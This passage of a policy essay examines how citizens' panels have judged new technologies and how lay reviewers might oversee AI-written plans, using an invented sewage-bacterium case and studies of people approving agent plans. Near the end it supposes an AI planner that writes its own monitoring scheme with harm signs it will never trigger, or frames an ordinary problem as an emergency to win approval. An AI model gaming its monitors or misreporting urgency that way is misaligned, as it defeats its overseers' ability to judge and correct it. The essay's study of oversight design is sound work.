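Finally, panels rarely meet again. The Australian working party had written that a review after five years "must include public consultation", but the council never endorsed its report. The council consulted experts in 2008 and lifted the moratorium the following year without asking the public. Cook's *What constitutes adequate public consultation?* (2011) argues that even the earlier rounds had not allowed meaningful engagement. In Canada, Cheng's account, which runs to 2015, mentions no later meeting of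 the 107 panellists. Officials could now ask them about the American trials. CDTRP, a Canadian transplant research network, is funding a study of views on animal transplants that cites those trials, but it will question people with a stake in kidney transplants.

Sometimes the panel meets after the decision. The Swiss parliament rejected a ban on animal transplants in 1999 and passed a law permitting them with authorisation. A Swiss consensus conference on transplantation met the following year. Most of its members supported the research, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had asked for a delay. Lang and Griessler found the same order of events in other countries and concluded that lay assessments of animal transplants had mostly run alongside policy-making without feeding into it. A panel that meets this late can still help to decide how officials supervise a technology,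 but it has to meet while a delay is still possible if its members want a say in whether to wait.

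## What lay panels have asked of AI systems

The Swiss panel on transplants met after parliament had passed its law. Panels on AI also come late for the tools that people already use. In 2025, the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, surveyed 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland and found that 87 per cent had used at least one AI tool (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). AI agents, which plan and act for their users, for example by making purchases, are newer. In late 2025 companies were still working out how much agents should do without asking, so a panel on agents could still hope to influence how companies introduced them.

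### Approval before an agent acts

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online deliberative poll on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes them as nationally representative samples.

The participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as needing the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. People in both countries also preferred agents that adapt to local culture, but wanted the agent to ask about a user's customs rather than infer them from location or language.

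Requiring a user's final approval for each action an AI agent takes is a form of conditional approval, with a condition that panels on genetically modified food had no way to set. Those panels relied on regulators to judge each product, whereas final approval lets the person whose money or health is at stake decide on each action. The requirement also places little burden on companies, which do not have to prove anything about agents in general. It protects users only if they can tell a good action from a bad one.

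Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated on the forum, and all had an obvious interest in the public trusting AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the advance announcement, said the forum would "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, though one of these organisations, the Collective Intelligence Project, was also advising the forum.

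The companies' involvement does not seem to have produced a flattering answer, since PayPal can hardly have hoped for caution about financial tasks. Their influence is easier to see in the questions. Meta lists two guiding questions, on how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither invites the answer that companies should hold agents back for now. Participants could also answer only what the questionnaire asked, so the result shows that final approval would reassure people but gives little evidence of whether they would have preferred, for instance, independent testing.

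Stanford's announcement and Meta's summary give the direction of opinion without percentages. "More open" could describe most of the people who had been wary or only a few of them, and a company deciding whether an agent may move money would need to know which. Alice Siu, associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, has announced another industry-wide forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. *Understanding AI Adoption*, the lab's page about a July 2026 symposium, still lists only the 2025 forum. The symposium was about what leads people to adopt AI, which companies need to know, but that question leaves out whether people should adopt it.

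The result fits what Meta and the lab had found in earlier forums. In the first, on chatbots, the gap between people who used them and people who did not generally narrowed during the discussions (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). The second brought together nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), another 1,033 people answered the questionnaires before and after without joining any discussion. If opinion had moved in both groups, the likelier cause would have been something other than the discussion, such as the news. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, a recurring theme in the two forums was that people were open to many uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

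### Panels that wrote their own demands

A month before the forum on agents, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on rules that legislators had already written. Participants discussed proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67.

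Groups of this size can show only large effects. If about half of each group supports a proposal, the difference between participants and their control group has to be about 9 percentage points nationally, and about 18 in Colorado, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Three other panels wrote their own recommendations. The EPFL centre and the University of Geneva recruited the Swiss citizens' assembly by sending a questionnaire to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing to attend, and a weighted random draw picked 40, balanced as far as possible by age, sex, education and political position. The 40 members met for four days in November 2025, chose five issues and wrote four proposals on each.

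IPPOSI, a body that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised an Irish jury of 24 people to consider AI in healthcare between September and December 2024. RTÉ reported that any adult living in Ireland could apply, so the jurors were people interested enough to do so. They met online and in person over 12 weeks and made 25 recommendations, according to *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025).

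The last panel judged neurotechnology, a technology close to AI. It consists of devices that record signals from the brain and nervous system, and in some cases send signals back. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had the innovation charity Nesta convene a jury of 20 members of the public. *Neurodata on the regulatory radar* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the jury.

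The table sorts the main demands from these three panels and the forum on agents.

| Type of demand | What the panels asked for |
|---|---|
| Limits on use | Agents forum: caution over medical and financial tasks. Swiss assembly: no systematic use of AI in every area of life. Neurotechnology jury: no tracking of employees' focus or students' productivity |
| Human approval | Agents forum: the user's approval before an action is final. Swiss assembly: AI should not make decisions in people's place. Irish jury: AI should always work alongside humans |
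| Disclosure | Agents forum: notice that one is dealing with an agent. Swiss assembly: a label for work made by humans. Irish jury: openness about the use of AI |
| Monitoring | Swiss assembly: an independent audit body. Irish jury: a statutory regulator, and human monitoring of the tools |
| Stages | Irish jury: early use of low-risk tools |
| Halt | None |

### Limits, labels and inspectors

The limits on use depended on whether people could refuse. The neurotechnology jurors were comfortable with devices whose users control their own data, such as tools for sleep and mood, or fatigue trackers that help prevent accidents at work. Nesta reports that they opposed using brain data to monitor employees or students, partly because it is hard to withdraw consent from an employer or a teacher. The same sensor could be acceptable in one workplace but not in another, and a regulator who approved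 devices without considering their use would miss this distinction. The Swiss participants asked more broadly that everyone be able to choose whether to use AI.

Panels asked for disclosure of both AI and human work. The forum on agents wanted the machine to identify itself, and 90 per cent of the people in EPFL's survey agreed that AI systems should always do so. The Swiss assembly also wanted a label for work made by humans, with proof of human origin and a tamper-proof digital signature. Labelling human work makes sense if AI content becomes so common that human work is the exception, as organic food is in a supermarket. But a signature can only show who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, not that the signer made the work without AI, so the label would need inspections or rely on trust.

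The Swiss assembly asked for an audit body, independent of the companies, to monitor whether users and providers of AI meet ethical and good-practice criteria. Independence is one of the strengths of a good monitoring scheme, but the assembly did not name a harm to measure or a level at which somebody would have to act. An auditor who checks only for good practice would miss harm caused by a company that follows every rule. The Danish panel's rule on withdrawing licences had the same weakness. The assembly also proposed a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, which would be hard to collect because firms rarely cut staff for only one reason.

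The Irish jury came closest to proposing a staged introduction. It backed the "early, low-risk deployment" of high-quality tools under human monitoring, according to LBC's *Citizens’ jury calls for statutory regulator to oversee use of AI*, and it wanted a national strategy for the next five years. Starting with low-risk tools is sensible, but it becomes a staged introduction only if someone, such as a statutory regulator, uses the results to decide when riskier tools may follow. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland", and IrishHealthPro's *Calls for a regulator to oversee AI use in healthcare* (2025) adds that it recommended patient choice.

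These verdicts are more favourable than those of the 1990s panels on modified food, most likely because people already find AI useful. In EPFL's survey, 63 per cent agreed that AI makes life simpler and more practical, while 62 per cent were satisfied with the tools they had used and 5 per cent were dissatisfied. The Norwegian panel's main reason for waiting was that nobody needed the product, an argument the AI panels could not make.

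The Swiss participants also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, a statistically significant change, whereas the British discussion groups had become less favourable to modified crops. The organiser may have influenced the Swiss result. EPFL's report names four speakers, two of them members of parliament, and the one who introduced AI was a professor at the EPFL centre that organised and helped to fund the assembly. Participants rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is good evidence that nobody pushed them, but they would probably not have noticed if the speakers had left out an argument. Without a control group, it is also hard to separate the effect of four days of discussion from that of other events that November.

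### No panel has asked for a halt

No randomly selected lay panel appears to have asked for a halt to AI development. The Swiss assembly remarked that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but it concluded that politicians should act without delay and did not ask developers to slow down.

In a survey of the people from whom the organisers drew the assembly, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, the fear that usually lies behind calls for a halt. Slightly fewer, 59 per cent, were as concerned about job losses. Jobs became one of the assembly's five issues, with four proposals, but loss of control did not. It came up in the report's preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", as a call to limit how far AI systems can decide for themselves. Perhaps participants knew what to ask for when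 people lose their jobs, such as retraining, but had no comparable remedy for a system that nobody can control.

A larger panel's demands were no more drastic. In 2026 the European Commission brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states to discuss democratic resilience, with AI among the topics. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that they made 23 recommendations. They wanted citizens to benefit from technology's opportunities, with its risks properly managed, according to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*.

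Most of the neurotechnology jurors advised against a ban and wanted a high bar for approval instead. They worried that a ban would stifle innovation, put Britain at a disadvantage and hinder medical advances. MLex's *Don't ban neurotech, ensure strong regulation of brain data, watchdog report says* (2026) highlighted the last of these concerns. The jurors considered what would be lost without the technology, which panels on modified food seldom did.

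The closest thing to a lay call for a halt came from a self-selected group. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Project Save the World, a campaign connected with the Canadian journal, invited its members to study the risks of AI at home and discuss them over five weeks from late October 2025. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) reports that the participants discussed "at length" whether developers know enough to keep AI under human control. They agreed by consensus that, ideally, the world would pause AI development until designers could build systems that keep deferring to human preferences and avoid irreversible actions.

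That is a moratorium with a condition for ending it. The condition is more specific than the one the Canadian transplant forums proposed, though somebody would still have to decide when a system defers reliably enough. The group then dropped the idea as unrealistic, because people already use AI in so many important projects. This is the Collingridge dilemma as faced by people who wanted to wait. The group did not recommend a halt, even though its members had volunteered out of concern about global dangers and the experts they cite on AI escaping control, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, are among the most worried in the field.

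### Polls on pausing AI

Opinion poll results seem to differ from the panels' verdicts. In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive American polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and would ban outright any "superintelligent" system that surpasses human thinking and can resist being shut down. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Support was 72 per cent among Democrats, 70 per cent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 per cent among Republicans.

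The figure combines a temporary halt with a permanent ban, and a voter who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. Another poll, on a question closer to the permanent ban, found much less support. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The public figures in that headline had signed a statement asking for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. The buy-in condition raises the question of who would measure it, and how.

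The polls and panels differ too much to show that deliberation makes people less willing to stop AI. The polls asked about systems more capable than people, whereas the panels discussed shopping agents, diagnostic tools and jobs. Someone can consistently want superintelligence banned and also want an agent that books a train ticket once the user approves. The countries also differed, as did the news at the time. The panels met between late 2024 and March 2026, while the bill came after reports of AI agents escaping human control and breaking into outside computer systems.

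The earlier sections include only one case where researchers put the same question to a panel and a telephone sample. It concerned animal transplants in Canada, and the people who had deliberated were more cautious. Nobody seems to have run that comparison on a halt to AI. A deliberative poll could do so fairly easily by asking the Data for Progress question at the beginning and end of a weekend, with the halt and the ban as separate items.

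Polls show more clearly that people want action than which action they want. Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but few agree on what should come first or who should be responsible. Rose, who works at IBM, takes this as a reason to involve the public more closely. The Swiss assembly had to set such priorities because it could keep only five of the eight groups of issues it had identified, so it merged some and dropped one as a separate theme.

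### Questions nobody put to the panels

Nearly all of these panels judged uses of AI that people can picture. Most participants know what it means for a bank transfer to go to the wrong person or for a computer to miss a tumour, and witnesses can give some idea of how often these errors happen. None of the randomly selected panels had to judge a system whose consequences nobody could describe.

The organisers are part of the explanation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which compares citizens' assemblies with AI tools that gather opinion, argues that assemblies depend on sponsors and committees, tend to inherit questions that others have framed, and work on them almost as if solving a mathematical problem. The neurotechnology jury had to say how to "make the most of the benefits of neurotechnology while managing the risks", which presupposes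 that there are benefits and that the risks are manageable. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* reports that the organisers of a 30-person Australian jury in 2023 asked "under which circumstances, if any" health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Like the question put to the Canadian transplant forums, this wording invites a list of conditions.

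Framing is only part of the explanation, because the Swiss participants picked their own issues and chose jobs, copyright, cybercrime and dependence on chatbots. People with four days to produce proposals probably turn to problems they can imagine addressing with a law or a budget.

*Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, by Pop Stefanija and Heyman, describes a jury in Brussels that considered a speculative AI system for sharing out electricity during a brownout, a partial failure of supply. The jurors were a representative sample of residents. The system did not exist, so no witness could report how it had behaved, but it was largely clear what could go wrong. Residents could easily imagine losing power while a neighbour kept it, and their task was to weigh the competing values.

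The panels' labels also depend on knowledge that may be missing. "Low-risk" worked as a condition for the Irish jury and the forum on agents because people had a rough idea of what each task could lead to. Booking a table, for example, is low-risk if the worst outcome is a wasted evening. If nobody knows what an action might lead to, nobody can tell whether it is low-risk, and a rule that allows low-risk actions will mistakenly allow some of the most dangerous ones.

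*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes that a representative citizens' assembly help decide how fast the most capable AI systems should advance, a question missing from earlier panels. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They compare AI companies and governments to hunters who would all do best by catching a stag together, but each settle for a hare if they fear the others will leave. In their view, every company and country would gain more from a shared slowdown than from a temporary lead, provided it could trust the others.

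Outside evaluators working inside the companies would provide some of that trust. But Landemore and Tang point out that the companies bring in these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, which will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They think an assembly drawn from all of humanity, and independent of both companies and governments, could do better. Its members would have to judge systems that do not yet exist, after hearing witnesses who disagree about whether those systems could end human life.

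## How lay reviewers would probably treat AI plans with unforeseeable results

No randomly chosen panel has yet judged an AI-written plan whose results nobody could foresee. But some researchers have proposed AI designs in which people would routinely face such plans. Those designs would allow lay reviewers, and the verdicts of past panels allow a reasonable guess at what such reviewers would decide.

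### Planning, checking and acting kept apart

The engineer Eric Drexler argues against building a single AI agent that makes and carries out its own plans. His open agency model, meant for large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, divides the work among several AI systems. People set a goal, some systems propose different plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose one. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan.

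David Dalrymple (davidad) proposes a more elaborate design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. People and AI systems first build a model of the world that people can understand, and stakeholders say what they want. AI systems then search for plans that do well in the model. Before anyone carries out a plan, the stakeholders receive a report on it and another on where the world is heading without it. They then decide together whether to go ahead, for example by weighted majority vote.

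Dalrymple now calls this draft largely outdated. He later developed the idea in a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call for social scientists to help make the technology governable through "representative processes of collective deliberation", the closest the programme came to lay review. ARIA has since cancelled the part that was to build a general-purpose workflow and now concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity.

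Both designs leave open who the people are, so a lay panel could take part at several points.

| Stage | What the AI systems do | What lay reviewers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Help people to express what they want | Say which goals and dangers are acceptable |
| Proposing | Write several plans | Ask for a kind of plan that is missing |
| Checking | Look for faults in each plan | Question the AI critics and outside experts |
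| Choosing | Report on each plan and on doing nothing | Approve, set conditions, defer or refuse |
| Acting | Carry out the plan in limited steps | Decide whether the next step may start |

### The likely verdict

Lay reviewers would probably approve a small, reversible first step with independent monitoring, and defer if no such step existed. This is an inference from panels on other technologies. The French panel on nuclear waste was open to burial if full-scale tests came first. In the Canadian forums on animal transplants, where one infected patient might have started an epidemic, 53 per cent ended up opposed to going ahead at that time. Flat refusals would probably be rare, because panels have mostly kept them for particular uses they thought unnecessary, such as antibiotic-resistance markers.

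The prediction is weaker for plans that would give reviewers something they badly need. The Norwegian panel had no urgent need for modified food, whereas most of the British jurors with genetic disease in their families were willing to have the law on embryo editing changed. The wording of the question would matter too, as it did for earlier panels.

Lay reviewers' verdicts may also vary by country. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys people around the world about AI. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that how much oversight people ask for often correlates with whether their society trusts institutions or technology more. Trust in AI companies was high in Asia, where trust in government was lower, and Europe showed the reverse. Most of the panels behind this section's prediction met in Europe, North America and Australia, so it may not hold elsewhere.

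### An invented plan for a city's sewage

Suppose a city's sewage works cannot remove traces of medicines, which end up in the river. An AI system proposes adding an engineered bacterium that breaks them down and multiplies in the treatment tanks, so the city pays only once. Other AI systems check the plan and find no known harm. But nobody has used this bacterium before, some of it would leave with the treated water, and no ecologist can say what it would do in the river over several decades. Past verdicts suggest what a lay panel would ask for.

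| Likely condition | What it would mean here | Past verdict that suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Look at alternatives | Find out whether better filters would do the job | Canadian forums on animal transplants |
| Small, contained start | Use one of the works' 20 tanks, and disinfect its water before it leaves | Workshops on geoengineering experiments |
| A way back | Be able to kill everything in the tank, and keep the old treatment running in the other 19 | British and French panels on nuclear waste |
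| Independent monitoring | Have a university laboratory test the river before and during the trial | Danish panel on modified food |
| Time limit | Let the permission lapse unless the city renews it | Danish panel on modified food |
| No resistance markers | Use a bacterium without added antibiotic resistance | Norwegian, French and Danish panels |

Judging by earlier panels, this one would probably forget to say what finding should stop the trial. It would help if its members named one, such as any trace of the added gene in the river.

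Even with that addition, the conditions cover only part of the plan. Tests in the tank can show whether the bacterium removes medicines and whether staff can kill it, but not what it does in a river, because disinfection keeps the bacterium out of the river. If the city later stops disinfecting to save money, the bacterium will enter the river for the first time, and nobody will be able to collect it again. The panel would then face the original problem, so a careful panel would approve the tank and make clear that it had not approved the release.

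Now suppose that the bacterium works only if the city treats its whole sewer network at once, because ordinary bacteria from untreated sewers would otherwise crowd it out. The city could not introduce it in stages. Nor could it reverse the introduction, because the works could not disinfect all of the city's water. Monitoring would still be possible, but it would begin only when the whole city and river were already exposed. The panel would probably defer, though it could ask whether the bacterium would work in a small town with its own separate sewers, which would allow something like a staged introduction.

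A delayed harm is more dangerous, because the panel might not notice anything wrong with the plan. Suppose the bacterium slowly weakens concrete, but the damage takes ten years to show. The city uses one tank for two years, ten tanks for the next two, and all 20 after that. Every review finds nothing. When the first tank cracks in the tenth year, the whole works has been running on the bacterium for six years. Monitoring fails here, and so does staged introduction, because the city relies on monitoring to decide when to expand. The panel would probably have approved this version, since it looks exactly like the safe one. Keeping the trial to one tank for ten years would have protected the city, but a panel would need some reason to suspect such a long delay before asking for that.

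In the last variation, the planner also wrote the monitoring scheme. The scheme may have a baseline, a sign of harm, a threshold and someone with the power to stop the trial, but it lacks an independent observer. A planner trying to win approval could choose signs of harm that its bacterium would never produce. Even an honest planner would watch only for the harms it had thought of, which it had presumably designed the plan to avoid, and would miss any it had overlooked.

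Lay panels are good at noticing when planners would be checking their own work. The Danish panel of 1999 accepted companies' own checks only alongside well-funded public ones, and a panel reviewing an AI's plan would probably ask outside ecologists for a second monitoring scheme. A second AI system might be less useful if it learned from much the same data as the first and so overlooks the same things.

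### A planner that knows more than the witnesses

Past panels relied on experts who knew more than the companies wanted them to, or who at least disagreed with one another. The Norwegian panel gave ecologists' views more weight than bio-engineers' on releasing modified organisms. This method would be less reliable if an AI planner knew more than every ecologist in the city. The ecologists might all approve a flawed plan because none of them could see the fault. They might also object to a plan that was safer than they understood, and the panel would be worse off for listening to them.

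Part of an answer is that the critics need not be weaker than the planner. Drexler stresses that very capable models could fill any of the roles, even when the work is divided. davidad proposes that some of the AI systems that build the model of the world search for outcomes that fit it but would greatly surprise people, as a good witness does for a panel. But the search can find only outcomes that the model can represent. If a model of the sewage works left out the chemistry of concrete, the search would never find a cracked tank.

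The panel would still be listening to two systems it could not check. Drexler suggests that people can reject poorly explained plans, and lay reviewers could certainly do that. But a good explanation is much weaker evidence for a plan than a poor one is against it, because a capable planner can explain a bad plan well. Reviewers would have better evidence if they asked for results that outsiders could see for themselves, such as a tank that ran for three years.

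### Two hundred plans a year

A panel normally judges one technology, once. The Danish Board of Technology allowed about twelve months to organise a conference. An AI system could write 200 plans in an afternoon, and the city could not convene a panel for each. The average consensus conference brings 16 people together for four days, so reviewing 200 plans a year would take 800 days of meetings, or more than two panels sitting every day of the year.

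Somebody would therefore have to choose which plans the panel saw. If an AI system chose, it would be making the most important decision, and it would have to choose by expected danger, which nobody knows for these plans.

The number of plans would be a problem even for a panel with unlimited time. Suppose each plan, after careful review, still has a 1 per cent chance of doing lasting harm. A reasonable panel might accept that risk for a useful plan. If the plans are independent, the chance that none of *n* plans does lasting harm is 0.99 to the power *n*.

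| Plans approved in a year | Chance of at least one lasting harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent |
| 10 | 10 per cent |
| 50 | 39 per cent |
| 200 | 87 per cent |

If each plan has a one in 100 risk of lasting harm and the city approves 200 plans a year, at least one such harm is very likely each year and the city should expect about two, even though each approval was reasonable on its own. To keep the yearly chance of any lasting harm down to 5 per cent, each plan would need a risk of about one in 3,900. When the harm is something nobody has thought of, no panel could tell a plan with that risk from one with a risk of one in 100.

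The plans may not be independent. If all 200 share a single hidden flaw, the chance of any harm in the year falls towards 1 per cent, but any harm will come from every plan at once. Plans that are harmless alone can also cause harm together, for example if 30 of them each take a little water from the same river. A reader commenting on Drexler's essay *The open agency model* made the related point that a system can drift somewhere people do not want even if every component is well behaved, as happens with the overuse of common land.

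Case-by-case approval, one of the conditions panels most often set, stops new approvals from resting on earlier ones. But a reviewer who considers each plan by itself never adds up the risks. A yearly limit on plans that cannot be undone would do more. If the city allowed no more than ten a year, the yearly chance of a lasting harm would be about 10 per cent, assuming the other plans really could be undone in time.

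### How people approve agents' plans today

People already approve plans that AI agents write, and research on how well they do it gives less reason to expect caution than the record of lay panels does.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people supervise an AI agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, some could do both, and 63 could do neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table shows the 63 who could only watch, with trust figures calculated from the paper's reported scores.

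| Task | Was the plan sound? | Share who trusted the plan | Share of runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | No | 89 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Pay off a credit card | No | 79 per cent | 78 per cent |
| Book a television repair | No | 90 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Set and change alarms | Yes | 94 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Book return flights | Yes | 87 per cent | 98 per cent |
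| Plan a trip to Japan | Yes | 81 per cent | 6 per cent |

Trust stayed between 79 and 94 per cent, while success rates ranged from zero to almost 100 per cent. The plan for two currency exchanges put both in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. The plan for the trip was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving a good plan did not guarantee a good result, so reviewers have reason to check again once the work has started.

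Letting people edit the plans did not make them better at judging which to trust. Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, but it lowered the quality of all three sound plans. It also made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

The three flawed plans were all for tasks that people considered risky, so the study cannot separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of risk. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Better models will make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the mistakes that remain will probably be harder to see.

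Later studies found similar problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents, ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, which found that people who checked an agent's listed steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster.

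*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) includes data on people using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for their own work. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

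That is a sensible way to supervise software, because a programmer can usually restore the previous version, but it would not work for a bacterium released into a river. Anthropic also sampled almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and Claude did the classifying. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists newer forms of oversight, including flagging irreversible actions and reviewing an agent's plans before it carries them out.

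People seem to pay more attention when reviewing whole plans than when approving single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of plans. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe but unwanted. Still, the difference suggests that lay reviewers would do better with a few large decisions than with many small ones.

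Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with the automatic check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own work might refuse more often. These caveats explain the decline over a session less well.

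If a city's reviewers caught harmful plans at the testers' rate, the chance of at least one getting through in a year of 200 plans would fall only from 87 to 82 per cent. It would be 63 per cent if they caught half, and 20 per cent if they matched the automatic check's rate. These figures are too low for the plans at issue, because the testers' command was clearly dangerous, while reviewers would have nothing to recognise in a plan whose harm is unforeseen.

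None of these studies involved a lay panel. Their participants worked alone and looked for mistakes that a careful person could have found. The studies' results can be consistent with the panels' record, because people who deliberate together about one unfamiliar technology tend to be cautious, while people who receive a long series of requests tend to approve them. How lay reviewers treated AI plans would then depend a good deal on which of these situations the organisers put them in.

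The organisers could also control what the reviewers see first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The Danish procedure happens to protect against this, because the citizens write their questions before the experts speak. A panel on the city's sewage could write down what it would want from any new organism before reading the plan. This would also offer some protection against attackers writing harmless-looking summaries to get past tired reviewers, a danger the Singapore Consensus mentions.

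### Panels that keep meeting

Most of the panels in earlier decades met once and dispersed, so nobody was left to notice when the authorities dropped a condition. A standing panel would avoid this. Mushkani's (2026) doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, *The urban right to AI*, proposes permanent groups of residents to oversee the AI systems that cities use to assess their streets.

Each group, which Mushkani calls a deliberative cell, would have 12 to 18 voting members whom the city selects to reflect its population, plus a few seats for interested parties. Members would receive pay and help with childcare and translation, and city staff would advise without voting. The cell would meet every three months, and also when something unexpected happened, such as a cluster of complaints. An AI system would have to pass four checkpoints between the first idea and routine use, and a fifth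 later, when the city decides whether to renew, change or retire it. For each checkpoint, he lists the findings that should trigger a pause. During a pilot, for example, one trigger is that the city has used the system outside its approved purpose. Contracts would let the city return to its earlier arrangements and specify when it must retire the system.

This supplies a stated reason to stop and people whose job is to look for it, which most panels' conditions have lacked. The cell's power is less clear. Mushkani says the cell should be able to block a project at the first checkpoint if the city has defined the project badly, but elsewhere it only recommends a pause, and a city council committee authorises the systems with the greatest effects. If the cell can only recommend, its advice might be ignored, as other panels' advice has been.

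The proposal would also need changes to handle large numbers of AI plans, since a cell that met four times a year would have 50 to consider at each meeting. Mushkani would save effort by sorting systems into four levels by impact and giving the lowest level only light checks, but a plan with unforeseeable results has no known impact to sort by. A standing cell would be more useful for decisions that a panel on a single plan cannot make, such as setting the yearly limit on irreversible plans, comparing plans that affect the same river, and examining a random sample of the plans that went through without review.

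Mushkani writes that no city has yet tested the scheme through a full cycle of buying, using and retiring a system. He also warns that organised interests could capture the cells and that members could tire. His safeguards include rotation and limited terms. These would also help here, because people who had approved plans for several years might come to resemble the experienced users of Claude Code, while new members would not yet have the habit of approving.

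### When the plan answers an emergency

Deferring is safe only if little is lost in the meantime. Suppose the engineered bacterium would also destroy a germ in the city's water that kills ten people a week. About 520 people would die before a conference on the Danish timetable reported, compared with 40 if a panel met within four weeks. Anyone who defends the delay has to show that the panel could learn something in that time worth those lives.

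davidad had emergencies in mind, since he designed his architecture to bring a period of extreme danger from AI to an end. On that view, rejecting every plan means remaining in danger. A slow reviewer also cannot respond to a hostile AI system that does its damage in hours. His report on where the world is heading without the plan would correct a weakness of lay panels, which have seldom asked witnesses what people would lose by waiting. It would put the ten deaths a week in front of the reviewers together with the risks to the river.

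It is hard to say how lay reviewers would respond. The Canadian panellists mostly opposed going ahead even though patients were dying for lack of organs, but those patients were few and the feared infection could have reached everybody. If the reviewers themselves drank the water, they might well accept a plan without any small first step.

The report on the consequences of doing nothing has to come from someone other than the planner, for the same reason the monitoring scheme does. A planner that wanted approval could describe an ordinary problem as an emergency, and tired or frightened reviewers would have trouble telling the difference.

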